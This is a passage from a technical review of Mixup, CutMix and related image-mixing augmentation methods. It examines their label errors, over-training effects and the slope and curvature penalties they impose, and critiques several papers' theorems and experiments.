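Guo and colleagues also found that accuracy on the reduced CIFAR-100 was lower at unsuitable values of α, and attributed this to conflicts. Chidambaram and colleagues dispute that explanation, citing their distance measurements and their results at α = 1024. Their evidence is strong for training accuracy but weaker for test accuracy. The mixtures were also far from the test images, with minimum distances of 11.9 to 22.1. But pixel distance is a crude measure of resemblance, because shifting a photograph slightly can move it a long way in pixel space without changing what it shows.

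Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, learns a range of mixing weights for each pair of images. An additional network learns to distinguish mixtures from real images, and training favours ranges whose mixtures are easy to distinguish. AdaMixUp had a lower error rate than both standard training and Mixup on all eight datasets. Removing the additional network raised the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.97% to 24.75%. However, AdaMixUp also trains on unmixed images, which may account for some of its improvement over plain Mixup.

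AdaMixUp was designed to avoid intrusion, and it mostly settled on nearly even blends. On seven of the eight datasets, including MNIST, the average range of mixing weights it learned began between 0.48 and 0.51 and was no wider than 0.035. Its discriminator distinguished these blends from real images with very little error. If near-even blends often passed for real images of another class, we would expect AdaMixUp to avoid them.

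Intrusion may be more common in other kinds of data. *inversedMixup* (2026) converts mixed text representations back into readable sentences so that people can check their labels. It distinguishes cases where the correct label is one of the two originals from cases where it is neither, and reports widespread intrusion at every mixing ratio. Replacing the soft label with a single label chosen by a language model improved results. Those mixtures combine learned text representations, so their error rate is weak evidence about blended photographs.

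As a remedy, Baena and colleagues suggest Local Mixup, which gives less weight to pairs of distant images or drops them. The method ranges from standard training, when no neighbours are mixed, to ordinary Mixup, when all of them are. It improved test accuracy on some image benchmarks. In high dimensions, though, mixing two nearby images can still produce a wrong label, and dropping distant pairs loses much of the variety that Mixup adds.

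### A lower bound on wrong labels

In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues try to put a lower limit on how often Mixup assigns a wrong label. Let $t(x)$ be the true class probabilities for an image $x$. At a mixture $\tilde x$ of $x_1$ and $x_2$, Mixup implies the probabilities

$$q = \lambda\, t(x_1) + (1-\lambda)\, t(x_2).$$

The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. Liu and colleagues compare the most probable class under $t(\tilde x)$ with the most probable class under $q$, and call the Mixup label noisy if the two differ. Their theorem is

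$$\Pr(\text{noisy label} \mid \tilde x) \;\ge\; \mathrm{TV}\big(q, t(\tilde x)\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_k \big|t_k(\tilde x) - q_k\big| .$$

As stated, the bound fails in a simple case. Suppose the true probabilities at the mixture are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and Mixup implies 0.9 and 0.1. The most probable class is "cat" in both distributions, so the label is never noisy by their definition. Yet the distance is $\tfrac12(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$, so the theorem would require a noisy label at least 30% of the time.

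The proof has a gap because it uses the full class probabilities where it needs the distribution of the most probable class. The bound does hold if each label is drawn at random from its own set of probabilities. In the example, independent draws disagree with probability $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42$, and coordinating the draws cannot bring this below 0.3. The slides for the paper also state the bound for most probable classes.

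The error affects Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Mixup must create noisy labels unless the true class probabilities change linearly between images. This doesn't follow if labels are judged by their most probable class, because the probabilities can curve considerably without changing which class that is. But Mixup trains on the soft label itself, so the distance of 0.3 directly measures how wrong the label is. Liu and colleagues are therefore still right that some soft labels are inaccurate unless the true probabilities change linearly.

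### Training for too long

Inaccurate labels should matter more as a network fits them more closely. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 without any other augmentation for up to 1,600 epochs, far longer than usual. For each training length, they recorded the test accuracy at the epoch with the lowest training loss.

On CIFAR-10, Mixup's test error fell until around epoch 200 and then rose, even though the training loss was still falling. With standard training, the test error kept falling. Mixup had the lower test error for about the first 400 epochs, after which standard training did better. Mixup's test error also fell and then rose on CIFAR-100.

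The turning point came earlier with less training data. It came much later when Liu and colleagues added random crops and flips, which they compare to adding more clean data. The error still eventually rose in these experiments, which used a tenth of CIFAR-10 or a tenth of CIFAR-100 and ran for up to 7,000 epochs. VGG16, an older type of convolutional network, also lost accuracy with Mixup. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Mixup differed less clearly from standard training, because standard training on the full dataset also got worse.

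Two newer sets of CIFAR-10 test images showed the same damage as the original set, but accuracy on test images with strong artificial noise kept improving as training went on. Over-training with Mixup can apparently reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs while improving it on degraded ones.

One way to see how closely a network fits the mixed labels is to compare its loss with the lowest possible value. At α = 1, with $C$ equally common classes, the two images in a pair have different classes with probability $(C-1)/C$. Even a perfect prediction then has an average loss of one half, so the overall minimum is

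$$\frac{C-1}{C} \times \frac12 = \frac{C-1}{2C}.$$

With balanced classes, randomly paired examples and mixing weights drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the minimum expected Mixup cross-entropy is 0.45 nats for ten classes and 0.495 for a hundred. A network reaches this minimum only by reproducing the soft label of every mixture, including the inaccurate labels. Late in training, a falling Mixup loss may therefore reflect better classification or a closer fit to inaccurate labels.

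Liu and colleagues propose that networks learn the clean pattern first and fit the label errors later. Earlier research found this order in networks trained with some random labels. If so, Mixup would help early in training, when the many mixtures provide extra examples of the clean pattern, and hurt once the network began fitting the errors in the mixtures' labels.

They support this with a regression model, where the label is a number. The origin of the errors is easy to see there. If the true rule is $y = x^2$, an even mixture of the examples at 0 and 2 lands at 1 and has the label 2, while the true value is 1. In their model the features are fixed, and only the weights $\theta$ that combine them change. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that fit the true values and $\theta^{\text{noise}}$ the shift that the label errors cause. After training for a time $t$, the weights satisfy

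$$\theta_t - \theta^* = e^{-At}(\theta_0 - \theta^*) + (I - e^{-At})\,\theta^{\text{noise}},$$

where the matrix $A$ depends on the features and the learning rate. The distance from the starting point to the right answer shrinks over time, and the influence of the errors grows.

With a single weight and $A = 1$, suppose the weight starts at 0, the right value is 1 and the noise shift is 0.5. Training moves the weight from 0 towards 1.5. It passes the right value at $t \approx 1.1$ and then moves away, so the error falls and then rises. If the shift is −0.5 instead, the weight moves towards 0.5 and never reaches 1, so the error falls throughout. A U-shaped curve is therefore possible in this model but not inevitable. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an upper bound on the test error, and the error need not be U-shaped even if the bound is.

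In a small regression experiment, Liu and colleagues used one network to generate target values for 20 random inputs and trained only the last layer of another network on them. Mixup's test loss fell and then rose, while the loss with standard training levelled off, although Mixup still did better overall. The rise began sooner with λ fixed at one half, where the label errors are largest, which fits well with the explanation that these errors cause the rise. But image classifiers also learn their features and use cross-entropy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the regression model may not fully account for classification.

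Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test by switching from Mixup to standard training partway through. When they switched at a suitable point, test error did not rise later. Switching too early brought little benefit, and switching too late left some of the damage in place. Immediately after the switch, the gradient on the clean images fell to almost zero, which suggests that the network had already learned to classify them. The gains that He and colleagues obtained by finishing on clean images may therefore come from removing label errors as well as from restoring suppressed features.

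### When area misjudges content

CutMix rarely makes two objects look like a third, since each region still shows part of a real photograph. Its labels can still be wrong because they depend on how many pixels come from each image, regardless of what those pixels show. If the pasted box contains only sky from a picture of a bird, CutMix still assigns some probability to "bird".

Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, measured how often this happens on ImageNet. They marked the labelled object in each training image using SAM3, a model that outlines whatever object a text prompt names. For every CutMix image, they then compared the first image's share of the area with its share of the visible object pixels. The two shares differed by 21.5 percentage points on average and had a correlation of only 0.59. Area tends to overstate the pasted object's share when the box is small, and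 the share of the first image's object when the box is large.

Some labels give weight to a class whose object is entirely absent from the mixed image. Nauen and colleagues call these ghost labels. In 13.3% of mixtures, the pasted box contained no part of the object from its source image, and the missing class received an average weight of 15.3%. In another 3.7%, the box completely covered the object in the first image, and the hidden class received 45.4%. Ghost labels were most common with small objects, appearing in a third of mixtures for the smallest fifth of objects. For objects that nearly filled the frame, the gap between area and content almost disappeared.

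Backgrounds carry some information about class, since open water makes "ship" more likely than "tractor", so these labels are wrong only if the object alone counts as evidence. Because the optimal prediction on mixed data averages over the possible labels, a network trained on CutMix should learn such associations. If a patch of bare sky comes equally often from pictures of birds and aeroplanes, the best prediction splits that patch's share of the label equally between the two classes. The area label therefore rewards a network for predicting classes from backgrounds, which can help on similar photographs but cause errors when an object appears somewhere unusual.

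Several earlier methods changed which pixels to mix so that the label would fit better:

- SaliencyMix chooses the pasted region by its saliency, a measure of how much each part of an image stands out or matters to a classifier.
- Attentive CutMix selects informative patches with a pretrained network.
- PuzzleMix rearranges patches according to saliency and local image statistics.
- Co-Mixup extends PuzzleMix to more than two images and encourages variety among the results.
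- SAMix learns where to cut during training.
- GuidedMixup finds salient regions with a method based on the image's frequency spectrum.

SnapMix instead adjusts the label, using maps of the regions that count towards each class. *S^2-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by mixing an image with altered patches of itself, which leaves the label unchanged. But its full recipe also applies Mixup and CutMix at random, so it still produces mixed labels.

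OA-CutMix leaves the CutMix image exactly as it is and changes only the label. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ measure how much of each image's object is visible. The first image's share of the label becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{oa}} = \frac{f_A}{f_A + f_B}.$$

In the absolute version, $f$ is the number of visible object pixels, and in the relative version it is the visible fraction of the object. Suppose image A contains a bird of 1,000 pixels, and the box covers a quarter of the image without touching the bird and shows 1,000 of the 4,000 pixels of a dog from image B. CutMix gives "bird" a label weight of 0.75. The absolute version gives it $1000/(1000+1000) = 0.5$, and the relative version gives it $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, because the whole bird is visible but only a quarter of the dog. The formula is undefined if neither object is visible.

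Nauen and colleagues compared the relative version with CutMix on two ResNets and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet at full resolution. Accuracies are in per cent, with CutMix first and OA-CutMix second:

| Network | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 79.83 → 80.58 | 81.78 → 82.56 | 61.08 → 62.82 |
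| DeiT-S | 79.14 → 80.42 | 83.43 → 84.18 | 58.86 → 64.94 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.26 → 79.79 | 84.08 → 84.31 | 59.43 → 59.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.34 → 81.41 | 87.74 → 88.19 | 61.79 → 64.48 |

The new labels improved accuracy in all twelve settings and improved calibration on average. Seven of the accuracy gains were below 0.8 points. The largest, 6.1 points for DeiT-S on Tiny-ImageNet, may partly reflect a weak CutMix run, since the smaller DeiT-Ti did better with CutMix on the same data. Against more than ten other mixing methods, OA-CutMix had the highest accuracy in all six DeiT settings but in only one of the six ResNet settings. OA-CutMix averaged 76.28% on the ResNets, almost the same as PuzzleMix's 76.23%, and mixed images hundreds of times faster. The objects have to be outlined only once per dataset, which for Tiny-ImageNet took about two and a half hours on one GPU, less than a single training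 run.

The results are harder to interpret when pretrained networks are fine-tuned to classify birds, cars or aircraft. For DeiT-S, OA-CutMix improved on CutMix by 1.5 to 2.8 points across the three datasets, though PuzzleMix did better still. Some of the ResNet-50 baselines look broken. On the bird dataset, ResNet-50 reached 9.44% accuracy without mixing and 49.62% with CutMix, but 83.00% with Mixup. OA-CutMix beat CutMix there by more than 30 points, and better labels alone are not a credible explanation for a gain that large.

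Nauen and colleagues argue that methods such as PuzzleMix help mainly because they bring the label closer to the visible content. In support, they show that OA-CutMix's gains over CutMix were greatest for small objects, where area labels are least accurate. But another experiment suggests that accurate labels are only part of the explanation. They shuffled the object outlines among images of different classes, so each label was based on the outline of an unrelated object. On Tiny-ImageNet, DeiT-S still reached 62.50% accuracy, compared with 58.86% for CutMix and 64.94% with the correct outlines. ResNet-50 reached 63.39% with shuffled outlines, compared with 61.79% for CutMix and 64.48% with the correct outlines.

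About 60% of the improvement therefore remained when the outlines belonged to the wrong images. Shuffled outlines still carry some general information, such as photographers' tendency to put objects near the centre. They also change how often labels are close to one class or evenly split, which could affect training whatever the image shows. Simple boxes around the correct objects recovered more of the gain than shuffled outlines, reaching 64.04% with DeiT-S and 63.96% with ResNet-50. Knowing where the object is helps, but much of the benefit seems to come from a better general rule for turning a box into a label.

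## How mixing penalises the slope and curvature of the classifier

One can rewrite training on mixtures as training on something close to the original data, with extra terms in the loss. These regularisation terms give some classifiers a higher loss than others that fit the data equally well. In this section, distortion means the effect of these terms on the training objective. For both Mixup and CutMix, the terms involve the slope and curvature of the classifier's output, but the two methods weight pairs of pixels differently.

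### Mixup as shrinking plus noise

Mixing image A with image B at a weight of 0.3 gives the same result as mixing B with A at 0.7. Every mixture therefore has a description in which the first image has at least half the weight. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, used this symmetry to rewrite Mixup exactly. Let θ be the larger of the two weights and $\bar\theta$ its average. The mixtures in which training image $x_i$ comes first then have the average image and label

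$$\tilde x_i = \bar x + \bar\theta\,(x_i - \bar x), \qquad \tilde y_i = \bar y + \bar\theta\,(y_i - \bar y),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training image and $\bar y$ the average label. Mixup is the same as standard training on these shrunken pairs, with random noise of mean zero added to both the image and the label.

When α = 1, θ is uniform between 0.5 and 1, so $\bar\theta = 3/4$ and each image moves a quarter of the way towards the average image. Images shrink less when there is less mixing, with $\bar\theta$ rising to 0.82 at α = 0.5 and 0.88 at α = 0.25.

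The noise has two sources, since both the weight θ and the partner image vary from one mixture to the next. At α = 1, the covariance of the image noise around $\tilde x_i$ is

$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{48}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top + \tfrac{1}{12}\,C,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the training images. Averaged over all images, this comes to $\tfrac{5}{48}C$. Shrinking leaves $\tfrac{9}{16}$ of the original variance, and $\tfrac{9}{16}+\tfrac{5}{48}=\tfrac23$, which is the loss of variance calculated earlier for blended images.

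Many training methods add noise to images, and some add it to labels. In Mixup the two kinds of noise are correlated. When the noise moves a cat picture towards a particular dog picture, it also moves the label towards "dog".

### Label smoothing

With ten equally common classes and α = 1, the shrunken label assigns probability 0.775 to the correct class and 0.025 to each of the others. This is label smoothing, an older technique that takes a fixed share of the probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Here the share is $1-\bar\theta = 0.25$.

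Carratino and colleagues prove that label smoothing makes linear classifiers less certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a prediction of 100% and highest when all classes are equally likely. If a classifier trained without smoothing has average entropy $E$, smoothing raises the average to at least

$$\bar\theta E + (1-\bar\theta)\,\text{entropy}(\bar y).$$

For ten balanced classes, the entropy of the average label is ln 10 = 2.30, so at α = 1 the average entropy is at least 0.58 even when $E$ is zero. The proof does not cover deep networks, but Carratino and colleagues saw the same tendency in LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its predictions were very confident after standard training, less confident with label smoothing and least confident with Mixup.

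Mixup, though, attaches the smoothed label to the shrunken image rather than the original. The original lies farther from the average image, so a network whose output keeps growing in that direction will be more confident on the original than on the shrunken image.

### The slope and curvature terms

The effect of the noise is easiest to see with two classes. Let the network output a single score $f(x)$, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ be the probability of class 1. The gradient $g$ lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. The Hessian $H$ lists how fast the gradient itself changes, so it measures curvature. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss near $\tilde x_i$ using only these slopes and curvatures. The first-order terms average to zero because the noise does, and the expected loss is approximately

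$$\ell(p, \tilde y_i) \;+\; \tfrac12\, p(1-p)\, g^\top S_i\, g \;-\; g^\top c_i \;+\; \tfrac12\,(p-\tilde y_i)\,\mathrm{tr}(S_i H),$$

where $c_i$ is the covariance between the image noise and the label noise.

The second term penalises steep slopes, especially in directions where the training images vary a lot. Its factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and close to zero for a confident one. Other methods that add noise to the input, such as dropout, have a similar factor, so their penalty fades as the network becomes confident. Carratino and colleagues point out that Mixup's label smoothing keeps $p$ away from 0 and 1, so the slope penalty stays active.

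The third term comes from the correlation between the noise in the images and the noise in the labels. It favours a score that rises in directions where a change in the image usually accompanies a change towards class 1. Together, the second and third terms pull the gradient towards the slope of a good linear model, whereas random noise in the images alone would pull it towards zero. Carratino and colleagues suggest this is why mixing works less well when images and labels are mixed independently.

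The last term depends on curvature. Upward curvature raises the loss where the predicted probability is above its target and lowers the loss where it is below, so the term is not always a penalty.

For example, suppose each image is a single pixel, −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1, the classes are equally common, and the score is $wx$. Standard training has no optimal $w$, because increasing $w$ always reduces the loss. With Mixup at α = 1, the loss is lowest at $w = 3.54$, which gives each training image a 97% probability of its correct class. The approximate loss is lowest at $w = 4.03$, which gives 98%. The approximation therefore limits the slope too, but slightly less tightly.

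Carratino and colleagues tested the approximation by training LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss. The training and test curves closely followed those of real Mixup. They left out the curvature term because it made training unstable, so the experiment supports the slope penalty but provides little evidence about curvature. They also found that networks trained with Mixup had the smallest regularisation terms of those they compared, but not the smallest loss on the shrunken data. Mixup evidently sacrifices some fit to the shrunken data for gentler slopes.

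### When the penalty has no effect

Carratino and colleagues use this account to prove that Mixup does not change the solution of linear least squares. A linear model has no curvature to penalise, and with squared error Mixup's extra terms favour the slope that best predicts label changes from image changes. Least squares without Mixup already gives that slope.

This changes if training also includes a penalty on large weights. In *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty, on data with more dimensions than examples. A mixture is a weighted sum of existing examples, so it carries no information about new directions. But it is typically closer to the mean than the originals, so the same penalty has a stronger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that adding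 a Mixup example reduces the expected error in estimating the true weights, given enough data.

The published shrinkage factor is $(1-2\lambda)^2$, where λ is the mixing weight, but the correct factor is $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$, the same as for the variance of blended images. Both are below 1 for any real mixture, so the argument still holds. If all the training examples are mixtures with α = 1, the ridge penalty acts as though it were 1.5 times as strong. Image classifiers are usually trained with a weight penalty too, so part of Mixup's effect on them may simply be to strengthen that penalty, although the calculation does not carry over exactly to deep networks.

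### Correcting for the shrinkage at test time

If Mixup trains a network on shrunken images, an ordinary test image is not quite the kind of input it has learned to handle. Carratino and colleagues therefore propose to shrink the test image in the same way and then undo the shrinkage in the output:

$$\text{prediction}(x) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\bar\theta}\Big)\bar y + \frac{1}{\bar\theta}\, f\big(\bar x + \bar\theta(x-\bar x)\big).$$

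With balanced classes, the first term adds the same amount to every class's score, which does not affect the probabilities. Dividing the scores by $\bar\theta$ is temperature scaling with $T = \bar\theta$ (0.75 at α = 1), which raises confidence. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, the correction needs no held-out data, because α fixes the temperature in advance. It can also change which class scores highest, because the network receives a different image.

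The correction does not exactly reverse the label smoothing, because smoothing acts on probabilities and the correction acts on the scores from which the network computes them. With two balanced classes and α = 1, a label of 100% shrinks to 87.5%, which corresponds to a score of 1.95. The correction divides this score by 0.75, which gives 2.59, or a probability of 93% rather than the original 100%. The correction has no effect if the average image is zero and doubling the input always doubles the scores, because shrinking the image and rescaling the output then cancel out. In networks with intercepts, doubling the input does not generally double the scores.

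On ImageNet, Carratino and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with two values of α and measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) with and without the correction:

| Test images | α | Accuracy, plain → corrected | ECE, plain → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 0.5 | 77.7% → 77.8% | 0.071 → 0.028 |
| Standard ImageNet | 0.25 | 77.5% → 77.6% | 0.024 → 0.029 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.5 | 65.8% → 65.9% | 0.042 → 0.072 |
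| ImageNet-C | 0.5 | 47.6% → 47.2% | 0.079 → 0.110 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.25 | 46.6% → 46.4% | 0.065 → 0.104 |

On standard test images, the correction greatly improved calibration at α = 0.5. At α = 0.25 it made calibration slightly worse, by about the measurement uncertainty. Accuracy barely changed. The same correction always made networks from standard training worse, so its benefit seems specific to Mixup.

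The correction raised the calibration error at both values of α on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with artificial noise, blur and other corruptions. The same happened on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary test photographs. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correction's disadvantage grew with the strength of the corruption. A fixed increase in confidence would be expected to do this, because harder images reduce accuracy. A network that was underconfident on the original test set may already be confident enough, or too confident, on these images.

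### Penalties on pairs of pixels

The symmetry argument of Carratino and colleagues does not separate the effects of different masks. Park and colleagues instead extended an approach developed for Mixup in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020).

The first step replaces the soft label with one of the two original labels, chosen at random with probabilities equal to their weights. This leaves the average loss unchanged because the loss on a soft label is the weighted average of the losses on the two original labels. The two images are then renamed so that the chosen label always belongs to the first one. The chosen label tends to come from the image with more weight, so this changes the distribution of λ from Beta(α, α) to Beta(α+1, α). At α = 1, the average weight of the labelled image rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The rewriting is exact, and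 *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) also uses it for CutMix.

The second step expands the loss around the original image $x$, treating the mixture as a small change. Let $r$ be the partner image, and let $D_{jk}$ be the average of $(r_j-x_j)(r_k-x_k)$ over all partners. The slope penalty for two classes is then

$$\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\sum_{j,k} a_{jk}\, g_j\, g_k\, D_{jk}, \qquad a_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-M_j)(1-M_k)\big].$$

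The curvature term uses the same weights $a_{jk}$. Up to second order, the mask matters only through these weights if every pixel is equally likely to come from the partner. In Mixup, $1-M$ is $1-\lambda$ everywhere, so $a_{jk}=(1-\lambda)^2$ for every pair. In CutMix, $a_{jk}$ is the probability that the box covers both pixels. It can be as high as $1-\lambda$ for a pixel paired with itself, and it falls as the distance between the pixels grows.

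The table gives the weights at λ = 0.5 for two pixels on the middle row, equally far to the left and right of the centre, with the boxes centred at random. It includes HMix and GMix, two hybrids that Park and colleagues designed.

| Distance between pixels | Mixup | CutMix | HMix | GMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same pixel) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A quarter of the width | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
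| Half the width | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Three quarters of the width | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

CutMix gives a pair of pixels more weight than Mixup does when they are less than about 35% of the image's width apart, and less weight when they are farther apart. Park and colleagues describe this as strong regularisation at short range and weak regularisation at long range. That description holds for each pair separately, but the products $g_j g_k$ can be negative, so a smaller weight does not always mean a smaller penalty.

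Suppose two distant pixels always change together in real images, so that every $D_{jk}$ is 1, and the CutMix box never covers both. If the score depends on their difference, with slopes of 1 and −1, the sum is $0.25\,(1+1-1-1)=0$ for Mixup and $0.5+0.5=1$ for CutMix. Blending preserves the relation between the two pixels, so a classifier that compares them incurs no penalty. Pasting often replaces just one of them, so the comparison becomes unreliable and is penalised. The earlier images with matching or different halves are an extreme case of the same problem.

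At the same λ, CutMix's total slope penalty is at least as large as Mixup's. For a given partner, the penalty depends on the square of the estimated change in the score. Averaged over all positions of the box, this estimated change is the same for CutMix as for Mixup. But with CutMix the change varies from box to box, so the average of its square is at least as large as the square of its average. The extra penalty is largest for classifiers whose scores depend heavily on which region is replaced.

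### Evidence from gradients and crops

Park and colleagues tested whether training has the predicted effect by measuring the gradients of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. For each validation image and each distance, they recorded the largest absolute product of the gradients at two pixels that far apart. Networks trained with CutMix had smaller products at short distances than networks trained with Mixup, as expected from the weights. Park and colleagues normalised the gradients first, so the result concerns their pattern and not their overall size. They also discarded the signs of the products, so the result cannot show whether CutMix discourages comparisons between distant pixels.

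In their other test, they compared accuracy, reasoning that CutMix should do better where short-range relations matter more, and Mixup where long-range relations do. They varied the range of the useful relations by cropping images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and resizing the crops to 64 × 64 pixels. The larger the crop, the smaller the objects in the resized image, and the fewer pixels those relations span.

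| Share of the image in each crop | Mixup | CutMix | HMix (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 58.3% | 64.4% | 61.3% |
| 25–40% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 67.6% |

The ranking changed as the theory about distances predicts, but the crop test does not isolate distance as the cause. Label errors would not explain the change, because ghost labels are most common with small objects, so they should hurt CutMix most with large crops. However, small random crops of the same photograph differ much more from one another than large ones do, so they already provide strong augmentation. CutMix's stronger regularisation may be less useful there. Mixup's 0.7-point advantage is also small enough that it could be chance.

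### Masks between blending and pasting

If the best weights depend on the task, a mask between the two extremes may be a safer choice. HMix pastes a smaller box than CutMix would and blends the rest of the image. A setting $r$ controls the balance, with the box covering a fraction $r(1-\lambda)$ of the image. Outside it, the first image has weight

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-r(1-\lambda)}.$$

When λ = 0.5 and $r = 0.5$, the box covers a quarter of the image. The first image has a weight of two thirds outside the box, so its overall share is still one half. Setting $r = 0$ gives Mixup, and $r = 1$ gives CutMix.

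GMix gives the partner image full weight at a random point and fades that weight smoothly with distance, which avoids the sharp edges left by CutMix's box. The weight follows a bell curve that widens as the partner's share of the label grows, but the partner's shares of the image and the label do not match exactly. With λ = 0.9, the partner gets about 15% of the image on average but only 10% of the label.

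HMix's accuracy fell between that of Mixup and CutMix in both crop experiments, as expected from its weights. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, it could exceed both. A PreActResNet-18 reached 77.2% with Mixup, 78.7% with CutMix, and 78.1%, 79.3% and 79.4% with HMix at $r = 0.25$, $0.5$ and $0.75$ respectively. But switching at random between ordinary Mixup and CutMix also reached 79.3%. Switching gives each pair of pixels the average of the two methods' weights, so most of the benefit may come from intermediate weights rather than any particular mask shape.

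Park and colleagues also prove that masks can produce any set of weights that exceeds Mixup's by something that could be the covariance of a random mask. Some of these masks need values below 0 or above 1, which would subtract one image from another or exaggerate an image. Their formula does not identify the best mask, because the penalty also depends on the network's gradients, which change during training.

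### How far the approximation holds

A second-order expansion is reliable for small changes, but many mixtures are far from the original image. Mixup moves an image a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the distance to its partner. CutMix replaces a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the pixels. Since Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, this typically moves the image $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the distance to its partner. At $\lambda = 0.9$, Mixup moves it 10% of the distance and CutMix about 32%, and at $\lambda = 0.5$, 50% and about 71%. The error in Park and colleagues' formula is guaranteed to vanish only as $1-M$ approaches zero at every pixel, but in a CutMix image $1-M$ is always 1 inside the box.

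They checked the approximation with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the two-moons dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents in a plane. The exact and approximate losses were fairly close during training. But their version of CutMix chose the source of each of the two coordinates independently, so it used neither a box nor neighbouring pixels, and the linear score has no curvature. The check therefore left out the features that distinguish CutMix on images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues' check of Mixup on the same data also included a small neural network, and the losses again agreed closely.

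The one-pixel example shows that the approximation can fail even for Mixup with a linear score. At $w = 3.54$, the true Mixup loss is 0.27. Carratino and colleagues' approximation gives 0.26, but the one used by Zhang, Deng and colleagues and by Park and colleagues gives only 0.12. As $w$ increases, the true loss rises again, while the second approximation keeps falling towards zero and so does not limit confidence.

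The reason is the switch to ordinary labels. With these labels, a quarter of the mixtures at α = 1 contain less of the labelled image than of its partner. For example, a picture that is mostly dog may have the label "cat". These mixtures penalise extreme confidence, and they are also the farthest from the image around which the loss is expanded. Logistic regression on the two-moons data would not reveal the problem, because no straight line separates the crescents. The classifier therefore makes some mistakes, which limit its confidence anyway.

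Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the score piecewise linear, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the curvature term disappears. The score still bends where the linear pieces meet, and the path from an image to a mixture may cross many of these bends, but an expansion around the original image does not capture them. *MixupE* (2022) shows that Mixup acts on derivatives of every order, so slope and second-order curvature are only the first part of its effect.

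Researchers still use the second-order argument. Islam and colleagues apply it to S²-FracMix, where the penalty grows with the square of the mixing strength. They argue that accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as mixing increases. In their experiments, it peaked at a strength of 0.20 and was lower at 0.50. This result only weakly supports their argument, because almost any form of regularisation would produce the same pattern as its strength increased.

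### From gentler slopes to better generalisation

A classifier with gentle slopes should be harder to fool with small changes to the image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove a version of this for two-class problems. Once a classifier gets every training image right, its approximate Mixup loss is at least as high as its approximate loss under the worst small change to each image. A low Mixup loss therefore implies some resistance to attack. The size of change covered depends on the angle between the gradient and the image. Because this size may be very small and the result relies on the same expansion as before, measurements on real networks are better evidence of robustness.

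Zhang, Deng and colleagues also use the slope penalty to explain why Mixup improves accuracy on new images. They rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. A set that fits noise easily can also fit the training data by accident, so lower complexity gives a tighter limit on the gap between training and test loss. For linear models whose slope penalty is at most γ, they prove that the complexity is at most

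$$\max\big\{(\gamma/\rho)^{1/4},\,(\gamma/\rho)^{1/2}\big\}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{rank}(C)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, ρ is a constant that depends on the data, and the rank of $C$ is the number of independent directions in which the images vary. The corresponding bound for an ordinary ridge penalty has the total number of dimensions in place of the rank.

The advantage over ridge regression therefore depends on the rank being low, an objection that *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (2023) raises. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the 50,000 training images varied in only 100 directions, the square root would fall from 0.25 to 0.045. But even slight noise in the photographs makes them vary in every direction, so the rank is 3,072 and the advantage disappears. The rank counts every direction equally, although real images vary much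 more in some directions than in others. A bound that took this into account might favour Mixup.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues' derivation also gives a penalty of infinite strength for nearly all the values of α people use on images. The strength is proportional to the average of $(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2$ over the Beta(α+1, α) distribution, and that average is infinite when α is 1 or less. This happens because they divide each mixture by its own λ. Park and colleagues' extension to other masks divides by the average λ instead, which keeps the penalty finite.

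Even with this repair, the bounds for neural networks do not cover ordinary Mixup or CutMix, because they apply only to two-layer networks with mixing in the hidden layer rather than in the image. They also limit only the gap between training and test loss. The earlier paper *Data Interpolating Prediction* (2019) likewise concluded that mixing reduces Rademacher complexity and that a larger α can narrow the gap. But a larger α can also raise the training loss, as the underfitting on ImageNet showed, so the test loss may rise even as the gap narrows.

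## Measuring distortion by what a model still learns about real images

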